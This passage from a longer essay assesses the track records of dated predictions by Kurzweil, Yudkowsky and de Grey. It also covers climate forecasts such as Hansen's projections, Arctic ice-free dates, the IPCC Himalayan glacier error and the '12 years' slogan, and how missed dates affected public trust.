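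The self-scoring should probably hurt Kurzweil's credibility more than the misses, because it casts doubt on his trustworthiness as well as his competence. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he was still saying that 86% of the 147 predictions were correct, and that 78% were correct "exactly to the year". Yet in 2010 he had excused predictions that came true late by saying he had specified them by decade, not by year.

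### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expects AI to reach human level. Unlike "cables are disappearing", this prediction has agreed rules, because the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against it in 2002. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. To pass the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

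*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding terms. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

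Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from living in a body and never gets written down, so a machine that learned from scanned books would fail to fool a smart judge. That argument has held up poorly. Today's language models learned mostly from text, and in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, tested GPT-4.5 after telling it to adopt a persona. Judges who chatted for five minutes with the model and a person picked the model as the human 73% of the time. These chats were much shorter than two hours, though, and the judges weren't experts at catching machines.

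Kurzweil's reasons have a mixed record too. He expected conventional chips to match his estimate of the brain's processing power before 2020, and the largest supercomputers did so years earlier. He also expected engineers to get the "software" of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells moving through its capillaries. Nobody has built such scanners, and today's conversational AI models aren't copied from a scanned brain.

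The bet appears to be still open in late 2026. Kapor can't win before the end of 2029, and Kurzweil can't win until somebody runs the agreed test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked whether a machine would pass in time, and in 2025 the forecasters' combined answer was 85%. On a similar question, about a long test in which competent judges try to expose the machine, their median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before the bet closes. Forecasters therefore favoured Kurzweil in 2025, by a margin that depends on how tough the judges are.

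Kurzweil prepared an excuse long ago for losing the bet. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted in 2010 that Kapor would win the money if that happened, but said his vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor thought a machine would take centuries to pass, if one ever did. He has a point, since four years is a small miss on a 27-year forecast and he said so before the date. But he also used that phrase to count 12 unfulfilled predictions as successes in his review of his predictions for 2009, and people would be right to insist on the rules of the bet.

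### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky now refuses to say when superintelligence will come, but in his teens and early twenties he named several years. The first appeared in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began in 1996, when he was 17. He reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years because people spend two years working on each doubling. Once AIs did the work, a doubling would take two years of their time, but they would run twice as fast after each one. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing speed would grow without limit within four years of AI reaching human level. He used estimates for the brain and for the computers of the day to arrive at 2021, and said he'd like to get there sooner.

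He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In a 1999 version of the essay he guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010, and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet. He wanted a superintelligence to exist first, so in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he set a target of building one by 2010, preferably 2005. He called this the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not the most likely date. Around 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to build a superintelligence, published its "best guess" that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding.

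These dates don't all count against him equally. The 2010 target was a deadline, so it can't be scored as a forecast. The institute's guess was a projection. The institute never had much money, though it's hard to believe more would have been enough, given how much computing power modern AI has needed. The nanotechnology date was a plain forecast, and it was wrong. The 2021 date was also wrong, even if he treated it more as a calculation than a prophecy.

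In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used this history to argue that people should be wary of adopting Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI. Many newcomers can't evaluate the arguments themselves, so they defer to people they consider experts. Garfinkel thought that anyone doing so should look at the expert's record, and that Yudkowsky's was at best mixed. He cited the nanotechnology forecast, the hope of building AGI before 2010, and Yudkowsky's later confidence that AI would advance in a sudden leap, inside one project, without much computing power. He thought these errors showed a habit of holding dramatic views too confidently, but that the arguments still deserved serious attention.

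In his defense, Yudkowsky was very young when he did the early work, and he had disowned it well before Garfinkel wrote. He tells readers on his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person who happens to share his name, and in 2008 he published a series of essays about his own mistakes. Other people in the discussion agreed that he was overconfident but thought readers should take his picture of the problem seriously and lower his probabilities. One commenter distinguished the question of whether he is an unusually original thinker from the question of whether his numbers deserve unusual weight. Garfinkel wrote afterwards that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

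The reply that Yudkowsky was young answers criticism of his dated predictions well, but it answers the third example less well. He was nearly thirty when he argued at length, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, for a sudden and local AI takeoff. So far, AI has advanced in several companies at once, with enormous amounts of computing power. That forecast matters more for his present warnings than what he expected of nanotechnology at twenty. Because it concerned how AI would develop, it also suggests that speakers who refuse to give dates can still be judged on their accuracy.

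### A timetable for ageing

Computing is the transhumanists' strongest subject, because computers did get exponentially cheaper. Ageing gives a harder test of their habit of dating.

Aubrey de Grey, who came to the biology of ageing from computer science, proposed treating it as an accumulation of damage that doctors could repair periodically. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, divided the damage into seven types, such as waste inside cells and cells that don't die when they should. Imperfect repairs would be enough if they added more than a year of remaining life for each year that passed, because treated people would then stay ahead of the damage while medicine improved. In an article for the BBC in December 2004, de Grey wrote that all the parts should be working in mice within ten years, and might take only another ten to work in humans. He thought the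 first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60.

In November 2005 the journal *EMBO Reports* published a statement by Huber Warner and 27 other researchers, many of them leading gerontologists. They said that none of the therapies in de Grey's plan had ever extended the life of any organism, and that the idea of reversing ageing this way within our lifetime "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". De Grey replied in the same journal that research into extending life reached beyond their field.

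By then the magazine *Technology Review* and de Grey's foundation had offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong that it didn't deserve learned debate. The judges included the biologist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In July 2006 they decided that nobody had done so, but the magazine paid half the money to Preston Estep and colleagues because the judges found their entry eloquent. Another judge, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, put SENS in a middle ground of untested ideas that some people may find intriguing and others are free to doubt.

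The two verdicts are compatible. Warner and his colleagues said the plan was wildly implausible on the evidence at the time, and the panel said nobody had refuted it. The challenge favoured de Grey, because it's very hard to refute a proposal that no one has tried. His timetable could be tested, and it failed, because nobody had the full programme working in mice by 2014 or in humans by 2024. De Grey had usually made his predictions conditional on funding, and he got far less money than he asked for. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that treatment would outpace ageing by 2036.

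Kurzweil has been forecasting the same thing for longer.

| Year he spoke | When he expected it | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | By 2029 | 13 |
| 2026 | Within about a decade | About 10 |

The first two dates come from Luu, and the third, which is worded more loosely, comes from Hopewell (2026), *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*. Over 25 years, the predicted date has moved about 25 years later. Luu traces the first date to Kurzweil's 2001 claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. The actual figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Since 1950, life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line that flattens, which gives no reason to expect acceleration.

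### Who minded

Scientists objected most to Kurzweil's predictions. Gizmodo reported that the biologist PZ Myers more or less called him a kook in a *Newsweek* profile, which also found many of his old predictions "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil wrote the magazine an angry letter.

De Grey's case shows that a dated prediction can damage someone's credibility before the date passes. The 28 researchers condemned his plan nine years before its first date expired. They lost respect for him because they found his claim implausible. A vaguer "someday" would probably have annoyed them less, but they objected to the biology as well as the schedule.

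Paying audiences hardly seem to have noticed the criticism. In 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported that Kurzweil had best-selling books and large speaking fees, and that Singularity University, a training company he had co-founded, charged $15,000 for nine days and $25,000 for ten weeks. Google hired him as a director of engineering in December 2012, two years after critics had gone through his record for 2009. Peter Thiel, the investor, pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's foundation in September 2006, two months after the panel's lukewarm verdict. Yudkowsky's institute outlasted the dates it had predicted and became one of the main organisations warning about AI.

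These cases don't prove that missed dates are harmless. Google may have wanted Kurzweil for his pioneering work on text recognition, and Thiel may have liked long shots. Nobody knows what any of them would have earned with better records. But people who buy a book about the future mostly want a vivid picture of it, and a score of its predictions published ten years later comes too late to affect the sale. Rennie thought a vivid picture might be enough for Kurzweil's readers, though he hoped no business was relying on the dates.

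By contrast, what Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 hurt his credibility two decades later, and among insiders. Outsiders had largely forgotten it. Garfinkel published his criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers were deciding whose judgement about AI to trust and a loss of credibility could change the most decisions.

### The record in 2026

The transhumanists' dates for AI look much more plausible than they did ten years ago. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, Kurzweil still stood by his date of 2029 in September 2026. By then it no longer seemed a wild guess. The AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher two years earlier, in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, the event Vinge predicted will happen within his window.

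Some people think human-level AI is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Kurzweil could cite such statements to claim an early success, but that claim would be about as weak as his score for the cables. The rules of the bet are far more useful because they set a test.

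If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's success should also be discounted somewhat. Futurists have proposed so many years that one of them was likely to land close, and in 2030 people will remember whoever proposed it. Good's date of 1994 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 came from similar reasoning about machines improving machines. In Kurzweil's favour, he chose his year in the 1990s, has kept it through long stretches when most experts thought it absurd, and has bet money on it. Keeping a date this way is much stronger evidence of knowledge than moving it at every interview would be.

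Kurzweil has done both, using the same law of accelerating returns. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that he tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. Several of his software predictions for 2019, such as good speech recognition and translation apps that people use in conversation, came true only in the few years before 2019, and would have been hard to guess from the methods in use in 1999. His law seems to work where cheaper computing drives the result. Someone deciding whether to believe him about AI should therefore give little weight to his overall score, whether 86% or 7%, and more to his record on software. Someone hoping to live much longer should look at the dates for ageing.

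## Climate: projections, deadlines and dated catastrophes

A single score for "climate predictions" would hide even more than Kurzweil's does, because the phrase covers three kinds of statement. Climate scientists project global temperature for stated paths of emissions. Politicians, campaigners and some scientists have named years for particular disasters, such as the loss of the Arctic's summer ice. Campaigners also set deadlines for cutting emissions. The temperature projections have done well and the dated predictions of disaster have done badly. The deadlines usually can't be scored in the form people repeat.

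### Old climate models

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that projected both global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They found 14 projections, dating from 1970 to 1993, and added the main ones from the first three IPCC reports. They compared all 17 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. A projection passed if its rate of warming matched the observed rate within the margin of error. Ten passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

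A projection can miss because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because its makers assumed the wrong emissions. McKitrick, an economist and frequent critic of climate models, splits projections the same way and treats the emissions forecast as external to the model (2020). To test the models alone, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other pollutants make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They divided each projection's warming by its increase in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts of extra forcing, and the world warmed by only 0.8°C because forcing rose by only 1.6 watts. Both work out at 1.85°C for a doubling, so the model responded correctly and the projection was too warm because its makers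 overestimated emissions.

On this test 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five that had failed the plain comparison now passed, and one that had passed now failed.

The most disputed projections come from James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist whose 1988 testimony to the US Senate made global warming front-page news. He presented three emissions scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible.

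| Projection | Growth in forcing compared with reality | Plain comparison | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen's A (high emissions) | 97% faster | Too much warming | Passes |
| Hansen's B (middle) | 27% faster | Too much warming, by about 54% | Passes |
| Hansen's C (drastic cuts) | Far slower, with almost no growth after 2000 | Too little warming | Fails |
| IPCC, 1990 | 55% faster | Passes | Passes |

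Scenario B overestimated warming by 54% and forcing by 27%, which implies that the model was about a fifth too sensitive, within the margin of error. Hansen had overestimated methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases, more than carbon dioxide. Part of his overestimate arose because governments agreed in 1987 to restrict many halocarbons after warnings that they were destroying the ozone layer.

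Hansen can fairly blame emissions for the error, because in 1988 he published three emissions paths and gave a temperature for each. But an official in 1988 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be also needed the emissions to be right, and the warming projected for the "most plausible" path was about 50 percent too high.

The adjusted test can also identify projections that were right by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs and assumed that the air would warm at once, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

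Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average was 0.69 with or without the adjustment, so the adjustment helped some famous projections, but the overall record is good without it. One of the researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, which is a reason to check the scoring. Anyone can do so, because the team published its data and code. It also listed Hansen's failures with everyone else's.

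The 1970s projections deserve extra credit because many scientists then thought that the world had been cooling for decades. Projecting no change, or more cooling, would have seemed safe. Nothing in the record of the early AI researchers or the transhumanists matches this. But climate modellers had an easier job in one respect, since they were projecting the slow rise of a single quantity that obeys well-understood physics.

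### Forecasts of catastrophe

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe made from 1970 onwards. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and none of those catastrophes had happened. About 43% of the 79 were stated without any mention of uncertainty. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and later ones 21 years, close to the two decades that Bostrom called a sweet spot for forecasters.

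The failure of all 48 forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can observe only the apocalyptic forecasts that fail.

The results also depend on which forecasts are included. Armstrong could draw random paragraphs from Kurzweil's book, but nobody keeps a register of climate forecasts to sample from. Any collection depends on which statements people remembered and put online, and bold ones from famous people are the easiest to find. Rode and Fischbeck singled out the biologist Paul Ehrlich and Britain's then Prince Charles for failing repeatedly, so the 79 forecasts are not independent. Charles's warnings were also closer to deadlines for action than to predictions of when catastrophe would happen. In 2009 he said the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. He could have been right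 about that even if no catastrophe had occurred by the end of the 100 months.

The collection therefore can't show how often climate warnings fail, and certainly not how often climate scientists' warnings do. It is better evidence of how people phrase such warnings and which ones spread. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, and forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's bias may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". Fame could explain some of this, because a famous person such as a prince gets coverage whatever he says and doesn't have peer reviewers asking him to state his uncertainty.

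### The Arctic without summer ice

In September 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank to almost 40% below its 1979–2000 average, a loss scientists hadn't expected so soon. According to Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free*, the IPCC's worst case that year had been ice-free summers by the end of the century. Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, projected that a nearly ice-free summer might come as early as 2013. The date appealed to other researchers because the ice kept shrinking faster than forecast. In the Foreign Policy Association's *Arctic summer sea ice could disappear by 2013*, Warwick Vincent of Laval University in Quebec says 2013 was starting to look more reasonable, "But each year we've been wrong".

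In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice*, Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues (2012) estimated the volume of the ice, which depends on its thickness as well as its area. The volume had changed little until the mid-1990s, then fallen by about 1,120 cubic kilometres a year, to less than 9,000 cubic kilometres in the autumn of 2007. At that rate the ice would be nearly gone in another eight or nine years, and they gave the date as "2016 ± 3 years". The standard deviation they gave for the trend was 2,353 cubic kilometres a year, about twice the trend. They acknowledged the high uncertainty and called the date a lower bound on the range of projections.

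Overland and Wang (2013), in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, showed how much the predicted date depended on the method. Extending the trend in ice volume gave about 2020 or earlier. Assuming a few more sudden losses like that of 2007 gave 2030, plus or minus ten years. Climate models gave 2040 or later.

Maslowski's date was formally a projection, because it assumed that the ice would keep disappearing at the same rate. That assumption is a much weaker defense than Hansen's, which was about emissions. People choose how much to emit, and climate scientists can't be expected to foresee those choices. But how fast the ice would melt was the question Maslowski's projection was meant to answer.

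Al Gore, the former US vice president, changed the date and presented it to a much larger audience. In his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, he had said the summer ice would disappear within 50 to 70 years.

| Speaker | Year | What he said about summer ice |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, in his film | 2006 | Gone within 50 to 70 years |
| Maslowski | 2007 | Nearly gone as early as 2013 |
| Gore, at a museum in Germany | 2008 | "May well be completely gone in five years" |
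| Maslowski | 2009 | Nearly gone by 2020 |
| Gore, at the Copenhagen climate talks | 2009 | 75% chance of a completely ice-free spell within five to seven years |
| Maslowski and colleagues | 2012 | Nearly gone in 2016, plus or minus three years, at the earliest |

Gore attributed the 75% figure to Maslowski, who told the London *Times* the next day that he would never estimate a likelihood so exactly. Gore's office replied that Maslowski had once used it as a "ballpark figure" in conversation (Putterman 2021, *Fact-checking claims that Al Gore said all Arctic ice will be gone*). The office also said Gore had meant "nearly" ice-free, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Gore at climate talks*. A few days earlier, Gore had gone further, telling a television interviewer that the rest of the ice cap would probably "go completely" within a decade. Henig and Bank (2009), in *Palin vs. Gore Climate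 Showdown*, pointed out that not even the most dramatic projections had the ice vanishing in winter.

The Navy's name then made the date seem more authoritative. In December 2013 a blog on the *Guardian*'s website ran the headline "US Navy predicts summer ice free Arctic by 2016" and attributed the prediction to a sophisticated new computer model. Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, asked Maslowski about the claim. He said the date came from the older, simpler method and wasn't a Navy prediction. His team hadn't yet used the new model to forecast an ice-free summer. Mark Serreze, of the National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) in Colorado, called 2016 "extremely unlikely", though he thought the summer ice might disappear as early as 2030.

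Scientists usually count the Arctic as nearly ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The September 2026 minimum was 4.60 million, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Every predicted ice-free date up to 2020 has failed. The ice has still shrunk a great deal, and the 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years. But Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend since 2007, the year in which Maslowski's line ended. Anyone who projected the trend forward from that year was using the steepest part of the curve.

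The forecasters lost credibility early among other scientists. Gavin Schmidt, who had been one of their critics, wrote in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) that Maslowski and Peter Wadhams, a British researcher who had also named 2016, had shown "much misplaced confidence" in an extrapolated curve. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied below the article that most of his and Schmidt's colleagues avoid dramatic predictions, partly because those who make them can expect ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

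### Himalayan glaciers by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Unlike the Arctic dates, 2035 has not yet passed, but scientists had shown by 2010 that the prediction was wrong.

In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the IPCC's 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 back through a series of documents, each relying on an earlier one.

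- In 1996 the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov published an estimate that the world's glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350.
- In 1999 *New Scientist* magazine ran a story about an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The study gave no date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, but the story gave 2035.
- In 2005 the campaign group WWF cited the magazine in a report on glaciers.
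- In 2007 the IPCC's authors cited WWF. They also said the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, apparently a miscopying of Kotlyakov's 2350.

Any specialist should have caught the error in the second IPCC claim, because the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. To vanish by 2035, they would have had to lose ice 25 times faster than they did between 1960 and 1999. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2010), a nearby table also listed one glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1965 as 135.2 metres a year. The correct rate is about 24 metres a year. Somebody seems to have divided by 21 years instead of 121.

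Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes a newspaper report in which Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on a different IPCC chapter, said he had written to the responsible author, Murari Lal, some months before publication to tell him the claim was untrue. Lal said he never received the letter.

The error stood for almost three years, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, repeated it. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that found no sign of a Himalayan meltdown, and Pachauri scorned the paper. He was still defending the panel on 19 January 2010, saying that even if "we slipped up on one number", it would take nothing away from the evidence for warming (AFP, 2010).

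The next day the IPCC (2010) said in a statement that it regretted its authors' poor application of its standards, and it called the estimates "poorly substantiated". It described the mistake as one paragraph in a 938-page volume and stood by the report's general conclusion that glaciers would lose ice faster during the century. The statement did not give a better date or say plainly that 2035 was wrong. The letter from Cogley and colleagues, which appeared online the same day, said plainly that the date was wrong.

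It is hard to blame the mistake on an overconfident forecaster, since nobody had calculated the date. It got through because each writer trusted the one before. In an email to colleagues, *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, Kargel (2010) called it "a paragraph comedy of errors" in an otherwise very accurate document. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), written by climate scientists, argued that people should judge an organisation by how it deals with its errors. By that measure the panel did badly in November and better in January. Later in 2010, the panel and the United Nations asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council recommended, among other things, stricter handling of sources that hadn't been peer reviewed.

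### How a range became twelve years

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. It projected that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if warming continued at the current rate. The *Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

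*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to that range. The slogan kept the early end of the range and dropped the other 22 years, along with the condition that warming continue at the same rate. It also treated crossing a temperature limit as a catastrophe. The slogan has a second, better basis in the same IPCC report, which found that holding warming to about 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. That is a real deadline for a particular target, but missing it would mean more warming, not the end of the world.

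Asayama and colleagues trace the slogan back to 1992, when governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Governments later translated that goal into a temperature limit, first 2°C and then 1.5°C. Scientists found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed "carbon budget". Dividing the remaining budget by yearly emissions gives the number of years left, and so a date. If 400 billion tonnes remain and the world emits 40 billion a year, the budget runs out in ten years. Two research centres, in Canada and Germany, put countdown clocks on their websites.

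Myles Allen, one of the special report's authors, asked protesters in a 2019 article to be wary of the slogan. Asayama and colleagues complained that most climate scientists, and the IPCC itself, had said nothing and so appeared to endorse it.

### The argument over deadlines

Asayama and colleagues think a deadline can undermine the action it is meant to produce. The time left depends on emissions, so cutting them from 40 billion tonnes a year to 20 billion doubles it. Instead of making the intended cuts, politicians under pressure may look for easier ways to gain time. They could let temperatures pass the limit for a while, on the promise of lowering them later. Or they could use solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. That would hold the temperature down without cutting emissions, but somebody would eventually have to remove the carbon or keep up the cooling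 indefinitely.

They also worry that trust could suffer when the date arrives. A countdown suggests sudden catastrophe at the deadline, whereas climate damage is more likely to come gradually and in bursts. If 2031 looks much like 2029, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. They add that talk of emergency can help people who want authoritarian government, that a single date draws attention away from questions such as whether a policy is fair, and that alarming messages mostly reach people who are already worried.

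They concede that a deadline makes sense as communication, because running out of time feels more urgent to most people than a tonnage of carbon. They credit the headlines with sparking the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. That may be too generous, because Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report, though the deadline later gave her movement a number to use.

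There is more to say for climate deadlines than Asayama and colleagues allow. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that climate negotiations and protest movements are already built around a temperature target, and finds the case against deadlines rather conservative. Asayama and colleagues call the 2030 date artificial. The choice of 1.5°C is a political judgement, but once governments have made it, the carbon budget follows from physics and the remaining time from arithmetic. Distant dates also have drawbacks. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* describes a proposal by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, who argue that plans aimed at 2100 could let dangerous warming happen in the next few decades and leave younger people to reverse it. They want near-term goals,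 though they weren't defending the 2030 slogan.

"Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay by seven prominent figures in climate policy published in *Nature* in 2017, set a well-known deadline. It said that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited it in 2020. Emissions dipped that year because of the pandemic, then climbed to new records. In 2024 the average temperature for a calendar year was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time. The Paris goal concerns the average over decades, so the world hasn't formally missed it, but in 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that the world would very probably exceed 1.5°C within a decade, at least temporarily. The essay's claim therefore looks sound for 1.5°C and remains open for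 2°C.

Even people who get a deadline right face a problem after it expires. They can say that it is too late, which discourages people, or they can set a new deadline, which looks like an excuse. They can avoid this choice by stating the consequences of missing the date at the start, such as how much warming each year of delay would add, because that remains true after the deadline passes.

### What the controversies did to trust

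The Himalayan correction came at a bad time for climate scientists. In November 2009 somebody had published thousands of emails stolen from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, and critics said the emails proved fraud. Henig and Bank found no evidence of fraud, and neither did several official inquiries. The email affair became known as Climategate, and the glacier error as Glaciergate.

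Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys of Americans from the autumn of 2008 and around the start of 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists as a source of information about it fell by about eight points. Trust in scientists fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views.

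Those figures cannot show how much a wrong date damages credibility. The second survey ended on 3 January 2010, more than two weeks before the IPCC's correction, and the emails had nothing to do with missed forecasts. Trust in the news media and television weather reporters, who had not written the emails, fell slightly more than trust in scientists. The researchers also considered the recession, a new government and unusual weather as explanations.

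British polling gives closer evidence of the glacier error's effect, because it covered the weeks around the correction. *Climate scepticism 'on the rise', BBC poll shows* (2010) reports that 75% of people in early February thought climate change was real, down from 83% in November. Yet among those who had heard about flaws in the science, 73% said the coverage hadn't changed their view of the risks. Britain was also having its coldest winter in three decades. People aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds, so the glacier error could have contributed more than they realised, but the poll can't separate its effect from that of the emails or the cold.

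In *The Climate Majority* (2010), the political scientist Jon Krosnick reported that 13% of the Americans he surveyed had heard about the alleged flaws in the IPCC's reports and thought they showed that climate scientists couldn't be trusted. For the emails, the figure was 9%. Some of these people must have distrusted climate scientists already, so the share put off by the errors was probably smaller. In *Public interest in climate change over the past decade and the effects of the 'climategate' media event*, Anderegg and Goldsmith (2014) found that web searches for sceptical terms spiked around both the emails and the glacier error, but they found no effect that lasted more than a few months.

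Recent surveys can't show how much the old mistaken predictions reduced trust in climate scientists. Ghasemi's survey of 68 countries, conducted in 2022 and 2023, found a gap between trust in climate scientists and trust in other scientists, and the gap was larger among people on the political right. A lasting loss of trust from wrong dates would produce a gap, but so would opposition to climate policy. If the dates were the main cause, people on the left should have lost trust too, since they also saw the predicted ice-free summers fail to arrive.

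Opponents have used the mistakes, and they seldom waited for a predicted date to pass. The day after Gore spoke in Copenhagen, Rush Limbaugh called the 75% claim an "abject, bold-faced lie" on his show, at least five years before anyone could have checked it. His evidence was Maslowski's denial. National Review, which also opposed Gore, was fairer to him and noted that Maslowski had published a similar projection only days earlier. Ashbrook's *They're Calling it Glacier-Gate* (2010) used the single wrong paragraph against the entire report, which it called "the basis for global warming alarmism".

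Such attacks mostly reach people who already agree with them, which fits the survey evidence. But an attack lasts longer when the prediction really did fail, because fact-checkers can't dismiss it. In 2021 a Facebook post mocked Gore for saying in 2009 that the North Pole would be ice-free in summer by 2013. The post merged his 2008 and 2009 statements and left out the 75% probability. The fact-checker, Putterman, corrected these details but still had to rate the post "Mostly True".

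The twelve years run out in 2030. Opponents will probably treat that as another failed prophecy, whatever the IPCC projected. Unlike in 2010, researchers know the date in advance, so they could ask the same people before and after it for their views of climate scientists and what they think the scientists said would happen.

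## Refusing to give a date or a number

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright said the mistake gave him such a shock that "ever since I have distrusted myself and avoided all predictions".

People who warn of risk refuse to give dates for three main reasons. Some think nobody can know the timing. Some think they could estimate it but people would misuse the estimate. Others think the date doesn't change what people should do now. Yudkowsky, who made several dated predictions when he was young, has since given all three reasons.

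### Nobody can know

Yudkowsky made his best-known case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which argued that people who wanted to wait until AGI was closer before working on its dangers wouldn't be able to tell when it was close. His examples included Wright and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

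Yudkowsky argues that an expert who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He adds that the date depends on the few people who know most, so everyone else is working from old information, and that researchers judge a problem by how hard it is with this year's tools. He asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five years.

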